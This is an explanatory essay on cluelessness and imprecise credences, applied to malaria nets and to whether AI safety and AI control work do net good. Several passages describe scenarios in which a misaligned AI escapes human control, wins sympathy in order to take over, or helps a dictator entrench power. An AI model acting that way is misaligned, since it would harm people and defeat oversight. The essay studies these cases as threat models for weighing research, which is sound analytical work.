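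Someone who cares much less about the distant future than about the present can reject the claim that long-run effects dominate. For everyone else, the hardest claim to assess is that the set is wide enough. Mogensen can't prove it and relies on intuition, because philosophers don't have a good theory of how wide a set should be. One proposal, that it should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, makes the set too wide in some cases. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which each coin biased toward heads is matched by one equally biased toward tails. The coin could have any bias, yet the probability of heads should be exactly 1/2.

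This premise is easier to defend the more people there could be in the future. The set needs only one member on which bed nets raise the risk of extinction by a tiny amount. The conclusion is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because it doesn't require a strong reason to think bed nets do harm.

Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations about where to give, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them while giving serious weight to both the distant future and our uncertainty about it.

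### Efforts to prevent extinction

Someone who accepts that long-run effects dominate might pass over both charities and try to influence the long run directly. Mogensen mentions reducing the risk of extinction, for example by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI. He suspects that the maximality rule won't require such efforts either. There is little good evidence that they work, and he doesn't expect any, because their results would take far too long to observe. People have to rely on intuition, which has a poor record in areas where we can check it.

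This claim is about what the rule requires, not what it permits, so it gives nobody a reason to stop such work. Mogensen presents it as a suspicion that needs further study. His case is less complete than it is for bed nets, because he describes several ways nets might do long-run harm but doesn't describe any for efforts to prevent extinction. Weak evidence that an effort works isn't a reason to think it could make things worse than the alternative. For work on AI, such reasons could include spillovers into capabilities and races between developers.

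### Problems with the maximality rule

The maximality rule can permit an option that isn't the best under any probability function. Suppose that under one reasonable function, population growth is good in expectation, so bed nets have an expected value of +10 and family planning −2. Under another, population growth is harmful in expectation and the two values are swapped. Make-A-Wish has an expected value of +1 under both. It is never the best option, but neither alternative beats it under both functions, so the rule permits it. A stricter rule that permits only options that are best under at least one function would exclude Make-A-Wish.

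Mogensen takes this reply seriously, but he isn't sure any family planning program is reliable enough to play this role, since many sensible programs have failed or made things worse. He also thinks the stricter rule forbids some reasonable choices. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they like to know the odds. No single probability for black makes both bets strictly better than the alternatives, but the maximality rule allows people to choose both.

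The philosopher Adam Elga devised another problem that applies to both rules. Suppose your credence in a hypothesis ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the hypothesis is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value under some of your probabilities, so under either rule you may refuse both and gain nothing. Defenders of either rule have to say either that refusing both is rational or that a series of rational choices can add up to an irrational one.

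Someone could avoid this result by choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Anyone who follows that rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. But the rule requires everyone to act as though the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which Mogensen considers far too restrictive. It can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

That happens because of dilation, in which learning something makes a precise credence imprecise. Suppose your credence in the hypothesis again ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether the hypothesis is true then tells you that either the coin landed heads and the hypothesis is true, or it landed tails and the hypothesis is false. Heads is now as likely as the hypothesis, so your credence in heads spreads to between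 0.4 and 0.6. It would have spread to the same range if your friend had told you that neither was the case. So you know in advance that whichever thing your friend tells you will make your credence in heads imprecise.

Now suppose you can bet on heads, gaining 10 if you are right and losing 9 if you are wrong. Before your friend speaks, the bet's expected value is +0.5. Afterwards, it ranges from −1.4 to +2.4. If you judge options by their lowest expected value, you will take the bet now but refuse it later. You would therefore pay anything up to 0.5 to stop your friend from talking. The maximality rule permits you to pay but doesn't require it.

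A defender of imprecise credences can answer that the information links a well-understood coin to a badly understood hypothesis, so we should be less sure about the coin. That makes dilation easier to accept. Accepting a loss to avoid information is harder to defend, especially when the natural response to cluelessness is to find out more.

Greaves objects to the maximality rule for a different reason. If both options are permissible, the donor can pick one arbitrarily, like a donkey choosing between two equally good bales of hay, and that doesn't explain why the choice feels so troubling. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. But the maximality rule does distinguish the two situations to some extent, because adding a small benefit to one option would settle the donkey's choice but not the donor's.

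### Precise but fragile credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis agrees that the problem is serious but denies that it calls for imprecise credences. He thinks we should make a precise best guess and admit that it is fragile, meaning that further thought would probably change it.

Suppose an act is worth +10 if a hypothesis is true and −10 if it is false. If your best guess is that the hypothesis has a 0.52 probability of being true, the act has an expected value of +0.4. Suppose also that after a month of study you would expect your probability to be either 0.42 or 0.62, with equal chance. You would then act only at 0.62, where the expected value is +2.4, because at 0.42 it is −1.6. Studying first gives you a half chance of +2.4 and otherwise zero, so its expected value is 1.2, three times that of acting immediately, before accounting for the month of work.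 If your guess were resilient, meaning that no amount of study would move it from 0.52, studying would be worthless.

Lewis explains Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases by how resilient our uncertainty is. In simple cases it is resilient, because nobody will ever learn which movements of their hand prevent hurricanes. In complex cases it is fragile, because questions such as the long-run effect of economic growth are very hard but not hopeless. He argues that donors should spend less time refining estimates of how many deaths bed nets prevent and more on these questions, which matter much more to the total effect. If he had to choose now, he would still give to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than flip a coin.

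He also has three objections to imprecise credences. The first is that any one probability in the set can block a verdict. If nearly all of them favor an act and one doesn't, the maximality rule doesn't rank the act above the alternative, even though we usually have some idea which probabilities are more plausible.

Evidence may also never resolve the differences between the probability functions in a person's set. Suppose the set includes every possible degree of confidence that a coin favors heads. However many times the coin lands heads, some function in the set will have started with so high a probability of a bias toward tails that it still predicts tails. Similarly, several studies and a systematic review could all find that bed nets increase the population, yet leave some functions in a donor's set that don't give that conclusion a high probability.

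Finally, we can't tell exactly which set of probabilities is ours, and small differences between sets can change what we should do. In the example worth plus or minus 10, a range from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the choice open, but a range from 0.51 to 0.6 requires acting. Few people could say which range describes them better. A precise guess is arbitrary too, but changing it slightly usually changes the expected value only slightly.

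Lewis's evidence that precise guesses are useful comes from forecasting. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2018 another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro. No country did, and he scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Across all his forecasts he scored about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone with a wide set of probabilities might not have known whether to accept even very favorable bets on these events.

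This is good evidence that quick guesses about messy questions can beat chance, but much weaker evidence that guesses about the distant future can. Forecasters can often start from how frequently similar events have happened, and they find out within a year or so whether they were right. Lewis replies that they often have to go well beyond past frequencies, for example when judging how much a rumor should change the odds that an official will lose his job. But nobody has learned the result of a forecast about the next million years, so we don't know whether such forecasts are better than chance.

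Trammell, whose work on cluelessness influenced Lewis, suggests that our guesses may be no better than random until we have thought about a question for long enough. That might take thousandths of a second for some questions and thousands of years for others. Lewis thinks the forecasting results point to the shorter end of this range, even for the hardest questions.

He allows that he could be wrong about this, since investigation might uncover an apparently endless series of considerations, each reversing the conclusion of the one before. He would then treat the long-run effects much as he treats hurricanes, with rough indifference, and a child's life could decide the choice. Bracketing, a proposal to set aside consequences we are clueless about, can lead to a similar answer. Mogensen argues that we aren't entitled to this indifference, because reasons we can't weigh against each other don't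 cancel out.

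## The case that AI risk work has no knowable direction

Mogensen described several ways that malaria nets might do long-run harm, but gave no such examples for efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected other people's worries about backfire in *Quotes*, has tried to provide them. He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, currently have no justification for thinking either that work on AI risk is better than doing nothing or that it is worse.

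DiGiovanni first made the argument in a series of essays and restated it in June 2026 on the EA Forum, a website where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good. The Forum then published a call for critiques, EA Forum's *CFP*, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the essays readers discussed from August 17 to 23.

### Three premises

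DiGiovanni asks what could justify preferring one act to another on purely impartial grounds, meaning for its consequences for everyone it might affect, wherever and whenever they live.

His normative premise is that this requires comparing total consequences. You need grounds to expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence of both acts, would find that the one you prefer has the higher expected value. You don't have to do the sum yourself, but it isn't enough that AI safety work seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb.

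The conceptual premise is that if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds to expect your idealized self to rank either act higher, or to rank them equal. The acts are then incomparable. DiGiovanni uses this premise to rule out comparing them anyway, whether by assigning each act an exact expected value or by insisting on a non-numerical best guess about which is better.

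The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of acts we might choose between. The main reason is unawareness. Some possible consequences have never occurred to us, and we have thought of others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous range of histories, some of which may be far worse than others. Unawareness differs from the uncertainty of someone betting on a die, who knows all the possible outcomes and what each one pays.

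If all three premises are true, we are never justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. That applies to doing nothing too, so it gives nobody a reason to stop working on AI. It also doesn't affect other reasons for acting. DiGiovanni points out that people can still care about honesty and compassion, and someone who works on AI safety to protect their own children doesn't need to know how that work affects other galaxies. He thinks we are "probably" clueless now, and that much more evidence and better theories could change this.

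### Whether the target is worth hitting

In the third essay of the series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that an intervention should meet. The first, implementation robustness, is that the intervention moves its target in the intended direction without causing side effects that outweigh the benefit. The second, outcome robustness, is that moving the target in that direction is good.

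Capabilities spillovers, risk compensation, races and badly designed rules are all reasons to doubt the first condition. Someone who worries about them can still assume that a lower chance of AI takeover would be good. Doubts about the second condition remain even if a project is certain to reduce that chance and has no side effects.

One such doubt is that if people keep control of AI, the people in charge may be cruel. Research that makes AI more obedient could help a dictator stay in power permanently. Whether AI rule would be worse depends on which humans and which AIs we compare. In a story that DiGiovanni uses, the narrator finds some human motives "pretty scary" next to those of the chatbots he imagines companies building. He also wonders whether humans or AIs would think harder before fixing their values permanently, and which would cooperate better with others. An AI that escaped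 human control might keep some of the decency its developers trained into it, or might fill the galaxy with something worthless.

AI systems may also have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. A future run by AIs could contain a great deal of value if they can have good lives, but might contain almost none if they can't feel anything. A human civilization that kept AIs as workers could mistreat them on an unprecedented scale. Discovering that AIs have moral status could therefore make human rule look worse and AI rule look better, although AIs could also mistreat one another.

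DiGiovanni uses campaigns for AI welfare to show how hard these questions are. Suppose we know that it is difficult to tell whether an AI can feel, that most people want tight control over AIs but wouldn't if they saw them as persons, and that misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. It would still be unclear whether a campaign would do more good than harm. It might prevent atrocities and encourage cooperation, but it might also weaken safeguards or help a dangerous system win the sympathy it needs to take over.

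A surviving civilization could also contain vast suffering. Imagine one with 10 trillion happy lives and 10 billion miserable ones. If one happy life makes up for a miserable one, this future is very good. If it takes more than 1,000, the future is bad on balance, and preventing extinction would have been a mistake. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Even on that view, it doesn't follow that extinction would be better, because a surviving civilization might relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, among wild animals for example. If we went extinct, other civilizations might also settle the space we left empty, and treat their inhabitants better or worse than we would have.

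None of these considerations shows that an AI takeover would be good, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it would. They matter most to people who judge AI risk work by its effect on the whole future. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the deaths of the eight billion people now alive can set most of them aside and need only worry about the first condition.

### A worked case

DiGiovanni applies both conditions to AI control, the research program that Redwood Research favors. He sorts possible futures into four groups. In each of the first three, a different actor fixes its values permanently and begins to settle space. The actors are AIs that have disempowered humanity in the first, relatively benevolent humans in the second, and relatively malevolent humans in the third. The fourth contains everything else, including extinction by other means and possibilities nobody has thought of.

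He then guesses how much the research changes the probability of each group, and how good each would be, in arbitrary units. Multiplying the two for each group and adding the results gives the change in expected value.

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
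| Everything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The four probabilities must add up to 1, so their changes must add up to zero, and the change for malevolent humans follows from the guesses for the other three. The rogue future has a positive value because it might contain some worthwhile lives, so making it less likely counts as a loss.

The research does good on these figures. But if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, its contribution falls from 0.0200 to 0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122.

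The total can be negative even if benevolent human rule is better than AI rule, though DiGiovanni presents the case as one where human rule turns out worse. The total is positive only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. At a value of 1.0, the benevolent future would still be clearly better than the rogue one, but the total would be −0.0042. This is because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to "everything else", which has a value of zero here. So the case depends as much on what replaces AI takeover as on whether AI takeover is bad.

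Two more examples concern the first condition. In one, the rogue future is worth 0, benevolent humans 0.6, malevolent humans −0.1 and everything else 0.5. The total is +0.0005 if the research makes the rogue future half a percentage point less likely, but −0.0045 if it makes that future half a point more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent. In the other example, the research lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.2 percentage points. It does good if all of that probability shifts to benevolent humans, but slight harm if four fifths of it shifts to everything else, which has a negative value in this example. That shift could happen if the research contributed to a race that ended in a war with new weapons.

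A change of two percentage points is far more than one researcher could expect to achieve. But if every change in probability were a million times smaller, the total would also be a million times smaller and would have the same sign.

DiGiovanni lets the value of the benevolent future range from 0.2 to 2, and the effect on the chance of a rogue future range from a two-point reduction to a one-point increase. He admits that these numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and he thinks nobody has good enough reasons to narrow them down.

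We could average the values 0.2 and 2.0. Equal weights make the benevolent future worth 1.1 and the total −0.0032. The total is positive only if the higher value gets more than about 68% of the weight. DiGiovanni rejects averaging because he sees no reason to choose 68% over 50% or 80%.

The case shows that plausible-looking inputs can make the estimated effect positive or negative, but not that all of those inputs are reasonable. Anyone could build a similar table for almost any project by choosing wide enough input ranges, so the dispute is largely about how wide the ranges should be.

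### Which estimates are reasonable

Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think that uncertainty about AI risk work is much narrower. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021) argues that we should choose mainly based on effects on the far future. Even allowing for imprecise credences, they don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. At that rate, saving a life would cost $100,000, roughly 22 times GiveWell's 2018 estimate for malaria nets. If they are right, AI risk work is clearly valuable on every reasonable view.

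DiGiovanni answers that this underestimates how badly such work could backfire. In his view, the lowest reasonable estimate is below zero.

Part of his case is that it is hard to know what to conclude when we discover our own ignorance. Suppose a supporter of AI welfare campaigns realizes for the first time that the campaigns might help a misaligned AI take over. The supporter should probably become more pessimistic about the campaigns, but it is hard to say how much more pessimistic they should become about the objections they still haven't thought of.

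The possibilities we have thought of are also a poor sample. People notice ideas that interest them and pick up others from friends and whatever they happen to read. If seven of the ten considerations someone knows favor a project, that might reflect the facts or just which ideas they happened to come across. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much. Twenty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a million categories, too many for anyone to assess, and each would still cover very different futures.

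These are good reasons for wide ranges, but not every wide range includes zero. Greaves and MacAskill judge the lower end differently from DiGiovanni, and none of them calculates it.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026), a reader posting on behalf of the AI model Claude pressed this point by asking whether the set should contain every probability function that the evidence doesn't rule out, or only those that some specific consideration supports. The first standard makes the sets very wide. It would even forbid a 50% credence for the urn whose biased coins come in matching pairs, where DiGiovanni agrees that 50% is correct. The second standard would exclude a function on which AI risk work does harm unless someone could give a reason for including it.

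DiGiovanni accepts neither. He suggests setting probabilities as anyone else would, and including all the candidates whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary. This rule is usable, but it relies on a sense of what is arbitrary, so two careful people could apply it to AI control and disagree about whether to include the probabilities that imply AI control is harmful.

### Has history been full of reversals?

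DiGiovanni also argues that people trying to do good on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, so we should expect to find more. One of his examples is that early warnings about AI may have encouraged the founding of AI companies.

Ben West, a participant in the same session, asked for the clearest example of a reversal, and DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so if people replace beef with chicken, many more animals suffer.

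West wasn't persuaded by either example. By 2011, Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas, and in 2015 somebody told West that an AI safety institute was doing more harm than good for this reason. West thought the argument about small animals had appeared in a blog post in 2007. So people had known about both risks but misjudged their size. West also recalled that effective altruists used to search eagerly for considerations that would overturn their priorities. Ten years later, they were mostly discussing more precise versions of the considerations they had in 2016.

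DiGiovanni replied that people had understood the risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they couldn't see how the harm would happen. That may be true, but it makes unawareness hard to distinguish from a bad estimate, which more careful estimation could fix. If people really are finding new considerations more slowly, that is some evidence that fewer large ones remain, though people may also have stopped looking.

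Older examples show unawareness more clearly. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit distant generations. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea that a scientific revolution was possible or worth hastening. Another participant mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life. They could not have foreseen modern war, however careful their estimates. West thought such examples less compelling than they look, because research on how long historical events continue to matter generally finds weaker effects than people might expect.

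### Sandwiches and bounded agents

A common objection is that the same argument would apply to everyday choices. Someone eating a sandwich can't list all the possible consequences either, and might be overlooking a way it could kill them. If unawareness makes acts incomparable, it seems nobody can have a good reason to eat lunch.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related objection. We are all bounded agents, meaning our time, memory and computing power are limited. Even in fairly simple practical problems, we can't build precise models and we don't think of everything. Presumably we aren't clueless about those problems, so Ngo doesn't see why we should be clueless about what is best for everyone.

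DiGiovanni accepts that the difficulties are the same in kind but thinks they differ greatly in degree. His test is whether the ranking of two options changes when we fill in the missing details in different, equally arbitrary ways. The ranking doesn't change for the sandwich, because we understand roughly how food affects the body and have eaten a great many meals. He thinks it does change for the far future, where we understand the causes much less well and have a worse record of identifying the best course.

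This is a good answer about lunch, because familiarity and repeated success do limit how much an overlooked danger should worry us. It is less decisive about cases in between. Ngo asked whether we would still be clueless about founding AI safety movements if we had a theory of politics as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni thought so, because using a movement to improve the far future is too different from anything such a theory would have been tested on. West then asked about an equally good theory of movements that try to shape transformative technologies. DiGiovanni suspected that this wouldn't be enough either, but was unsure because he couldn't picture exactly how good the theory would be. He thinks the necessary theory would have to capture an extraordinary number of causes, but not that the far future is unknowable in principle.

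One competition entry explores the middle ground through a short story about a train on which each stop is a choice. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to kill everyone, and the choices gradually become more realistic. Stopping a hostile superintelligence from attempting extinction seems almost as easy a choice as not pressing the button, though humanity might have survived the attempt and learned from it. Persuading the US government to take nuclear war more seriously, a later stop, could backfire in many more ways. The main character's companion always gets off before the realistic stops, but can't say exactly where the border is.

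The argument doesn't need a precise line between comparable and incomparable pairs of acts, just as we don't need an exact height cutoff to call some people tall. But DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of acts available to us, so a single realistic pair that we can compare would refute it as stated. A weaker version, on which most large choices are incomparable, would be consistent with such an example and would still trouble anyone working on AI risk.

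West's own entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to treat all this as a shortage of computation. If we think of unawareness as the result of limited capacity for reasoning, we can include it in the analysis as one more term. The remaining uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about the world, which may be vast but can be represented with precise probabilities.

This works well for some problems. A chess player can't examine every sequence of moves, but knows the rules and could in principle generate them all. Someone considering the far future may not have an equivalent set of rules. More thinking time would have helped a medieval altruist only if it had led to ideas that nobody yet had. West also concedes that estimates of expected value may still vary enormously, so the proposal is a better defense of using precise numbers than of trusting the ones we have now.

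### Whether the unknowns cancel out

If we have no idea whether the consequences we have overlooked are good or bad, perhaps we can treat them as balancing out in expectation and decide by the consequences we can see.

DiGiovanni cites MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares for versions of this reply. He answers that not knowing which way the hidden considerations point isn't evidence that they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change our minds about the ones that remain hidden, so even if those had balanced before, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they still did.

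Robi Rahman, a reader, called this "great news" because if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions and we don't know what they add up to, which is different from knowing that they cancel out.

MacAskill's remark is about a different problem from DiGiovanni's. MacAskill was talking about how any act changes who is born over thousands of years, and Greaves also thinks those effects cancel in expectation. Overlooked effects of AI research are different because we know something about how they might arise, for example through companies that trust a safeguard too much, and this information doesn't point equally in both directions.

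One competition entrant defended the balance by imagining two hidden piles of objects, with only a few weak reasons to think one or the other is heavier. The entrant would treat them as equally heavy in expectation, so even a small piece of new evidence could decide which one to bet on. A commenter replied by asking about a light wind that blows dust from one pile onto the other. If the earlier reasons balanced, the dust should decide the bet, and anyone who finds that absurd doesn't really believe in the balance. But a small bet on the pile that gained dust isn't obviously absurd, and people who are comfortable with precise probabilities will happily make it.

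The size of the unknown effects may matter more than their balance. Suppose the effects we can estimate are worth +5. If those we can't estimate lie between −3 and +3, the total is between +2 and +8, and we can act without assuming that anything cancels. If they lie between −8 and +8, the total is between −3 and +13, so we don't know its sign. The reader who spoke for Claude asked DiGiovanni whether the known biases in how we think of possibilities could justify only a limited spread. Showing that this holds for a particular AI project would be a much better reply than claiming that the unknown effects cancel out.

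### Forecasting by degrees

We can predict dice rolls very well, elections and wars less well, and the far future hardly at all. A competition entrant argued that predictability declines continuously, with no point where forecasting suddenly becomes impossible. Forecasters have done well on events they had never seen before, using judgment where they had no formal theory. Next year will also bring surprises, so a critic who accepts their forecasts for it already accepts that past success can be informative about unfamiliar situations.

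DiGiovanni's argument requires only a gradual loss of precision, and he doesn't claim that there is a sudden break. Someone might put the value of a project between +4 and +6 for its effects over a year, between +2 and +8 over a decade, and between −5 and +15 over a century. The midpoint stays at +5 as the range widens, but only the century range includes both positive and negative values.

He also doubts that forecasting records are much evidence of how well people can judge total value. Forecasters usually predict one event at a time, in a world they understand fairly well. Judging AI control by its effect on the whole future requires many such estimates, as well as judgments about how good different civilizations would be. Our intuitions about this may reflect something other than the truth, such as which possibilities happened to occur to us. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting successes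 are weak evidence for those intuitions, but he doesn't know how to weigh that evidence against the reasons to distrust them.

The idea that predictability lies on a continuous scale is a strong objection to the claim that the far future is beyond all prediction, but DiGiovanni doesn't make that claim. It can't show that our predictions are good enough to tell whether an intervention does more good than harm. It does suggest that people should be more confident that a safeguard will make an AI takeover less likely in the next ten years than that the universe will be better for it. Most people working on AI risk rely on both claims, and evidence for the first doesn't also support the second.

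### Best guesses without a theory

People often know things before they can explain how they know them. Mathematicians may correctly believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and people learned from evidence for thousands of years before Thomas Bayes's theorem appeared in 1763. Similarly, someone might have a good reason to think AI risk work helps without being able to write it down.

DiGiovanni objects to such judgments because we have a poor grasp of the consequences, not because the judgments lack a formal proof. He thinks an act is better on impartial grounds only because of how its consequences add up, so a feeling that it is better is only as trustworthy as our grasp of those consequences. He treats the feeling as one more piece of evidence, and since we didn't know how to weigh the rest of the evidence, adding it may not settle anything.

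The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, which is that mathematicians eventually prove or disprove many of their conjectures and so can find out whose hunches to trust. Nobody has ever learned whether a hunch about the total value of the future was correct. An experienced AI researcher's sense of which safeguards will fail is much closer to mathematical intuition, since people do find out about failures.

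Mogensen and the philosopher Richard Chappell make a bolder version of the reply. If some acts are obviously better for the world than others, we can reject any argument that implies otherwise, even before finding its mistake. This is reasonable when we are more certain of the verdict than of any of the argument's premises. Many people would be that certain that curing a child is better for the world than poisoning one. Few would be as confident that a particular grant for AI safety research makes the next billion years go better, so the reply supports AI risk work less than it supports everyday kindness.

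Soares argues that we have to choose something, so we may as well use our best estimate. DiGiovanni agrees that we must choose but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to prefer one option over another. People without such a reason can still decide on other grounds.

Gregory Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman argue that precise probabilities lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular, because measuring the average quality of decisions already requires precise weights for the situations in which people make them. His objection is too hasty for ordinary forecasting, where we can compare predictions with results. But it holds for decisions judged by their effects on the whole future, because nobody can measure those effects.

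### What the competition changed

The competition drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, declined to award an additional prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry because none had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since two of the three had helped develop it. The judges did think some entries had found new ways to challenge the argument.

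The winning entry accepted imprecise probabilities but argued that they can still give us an impartial reason to prefer one option to another. For example, in a choice between bed nets, family planning and Make-A-Wish, the maximality rule permits Make-A-Wish, which is worth +1 whether population growth is good or bad. But bed nets are worth +10 and family planning −2 in one case, and these values are reversed in the other. Tossing a coin to choose between them therefore has an expected value of +4 in both cases, which is more than Make-A-Wish is worth.

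This is a real difficulty for the claim that no such preference is ever justified. It is less useful for choosing a career in AI safety, because it only rules out options that are never the best under any reasonable view. One judge gave the example of staying at a relatively responsible AI company, which might be the best choice under one probability function and terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. The judge also doubted that people could tell in practice which options are never the best.

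An entry that tied for second place objected, as Lewis does, that a single probability function can block a verdict. It proposed measuring comparability by degree rather than as all or nothing, dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by half the sum of their widths. For a project worth between −2 and +8, compared with doing nothing at exactly 0, the result is 3/5, or 0.6. For a range from 0 to 6, the result is 1, and any result above 1 means that the whole range is above zero.

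A measure like this lets a person lean toward a project without claiming to know its sign. It also depends heavily on the endpoints of the ranges, which people are least sure about. In the main worked case for AI control, the two totals, +0.0058 and −0.0122, give about −0.36, a moderate lean against the work. Raising the lower estimate for the benevolent future from 0.2 to 1.0 would raise the lower total to −0.0042 and the result to +0.16.

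## How to choose when the direction is in doubt

People with money, research time or legal powers have to decide how to use them, even when they can't tell which uses help. Several methods can guide the choice, but they lead to different decisions on the same application.

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant to a group that will brief American lawmakers and run advertisements about the danger of losing control of AI. If alarmed officials become more cautious, the campaign is worth +100 in arbitrary units. If they decide they must build powerful AI before China does, it is worth −100. The foundation's best guess is a 51% chance of caution, so the campaign has the same odds and payoffs as Project B.

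### Acting on the best guess

The simplest method needs a probability and a value for each outcome. The foundation multiplies each value by its probability, adds the results to get +2, and makes the grant unless it has a better use for the money.

This always gives an answer, but a slightly lower probability would reverse it, as with Project B. If the foundation can't narrow its estimate further than 45% to 55%, the maximality rule permits it either to fund the campaign or to refuse.

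Most campaigns change nothing, which is a reason to expect a small effect from any one of them but has no bearing on whether that effect will be good or bad. If a campaign has a 90% chance of changing nothing, and the other 10% splits 51 to 49 between good and equal harm, its expected value is +0.2, compared with +2 if it were certain to have an effect. Both values are positive.

A foundation that picks the best-looking of many proposals will also tend to overestimate its value. If 20 proposals are all worth zero and the foundation's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about +19 on average. To correct for this, the foundation should move its estimates some way toward the average for proposals of that kind. An estimate as small as +2 can then turn negative if the average campaign does even a little harm.

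When estimates are this close, it is reasonable to choose on other grounds. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people choosing a career should put a lot of weight on where they would be happy, partly because it is probably better for people who share these concerns to spread out a little.

### Paying to learn the direction

If the foundation could know for certain how officials would respond, it would fund the campaign only in the 51% of cases where it helps. The expected value would be 0.51 × 100 = 51 instead of 2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 49, more than 24 times the expected value of making the grant without it.

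Real studies make mistakes. The table assumes that a study has the same chance of being right whether the campaign would help or harm.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected value after the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 11 | 9 |
| 75% | 26 | 24 |
| 90% | 41 | 39 |
| 100% | 51 | 49 |

A study that is right 51% of the time is worthless, because even a discouraging result would only lower the odds to even, which gives the foundation no reason to change its mind. But one that is right 60% of the time is worth more than four times as much as the uninformed grant.

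Studies can also help someone who refuses to name a single probability. If the foundation's range is 45% to 55%, any study that is right more than 55% of the time will settle the direction, whichever result it gives. If the range is 30% to 70%, the study has to be right more than 70% of the time.

The foundation could show different briefings to randomly chosen congressional staff, then ask whether they favor stricter safety rules or a faster national program. The results might predict their immediate reactions fairly well, but would be much less useful for predicting what Congress will do in a crisis a year later, and almost useless for predicting the far future. Nobody can check how often such a study correctly predicts a campaign's total effect, so the figures in the first column are guesses too.

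Waiting for the results also risks missing the vote that the campaign hopes to influence. But if the delay halved both the campaign's benefits and its harms, a study that is right 60% of the time would still leave an expected value of 5.5, before subtracting the cost of the study.

A small grant can help a funder learn whether an approach works. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), explains that the fund's managers count what they might learn from a grant as one of its benefits. While working for an earlier fund, they were the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication. They did so partly to learn whether the approach could work. They now consider it one of their better grants, and report that his work has brought accurate messages about AI risk to hundreds of thousands of new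 people.

That is good evidence that the videos found an audience, but audience size doesn't show which way the videos moved viewers. A pilot for the campaign should record what lawmakers propose after a briefing, not just how many attend. The pilot could also do lasting harm before anyone learns from it. Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who did great safety work but really annoyed one particular person.

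### Hedging

A foundation that can't learn the direction might instead fund projects that backfire in opposite circumstances. It could pair the campaign with a group that reassures officials that AI is an ordinary technology nobody needs to race for. If alarm would have made officials race, the reassurance is worth +100. If alarm would have made them cautious, the reassurance weakens the pressure for safety rules and is worth −90.

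| Grants | Alarm leads to caution | Alarm leads to a race | Expected value if caution has a 45% to 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +100 | −100 | −10 to +10 |
| Reassurance | −90 | +100 | −4.5 to +14.5 |
| Both | +10 | 0 | +4.5 to +5.5 |

Neither project alone is clearly better than doing nothing, but doing both is, because together they never do harm and their combined expected value is positive throughout the range.

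The drawback is that the foundation funds two groups working against each other. It makes twice as many grants, and the best possible result falls from +100 to +10. If the reassurance were worth −100 instead of −90 when officials would have been cautious, the two projects would cancel out completely.

Hedging also doesn't show that the campaign is a good idea. If the foundation has already paid for the reassurance, adding the campaign still changes the expected value by between −10 and +10. The pair is safe only if the projects fail in opposite circumstances. If a military crisis would make officials race regardless of what anyone told them, both grants could be wasted or do harm at the same time.

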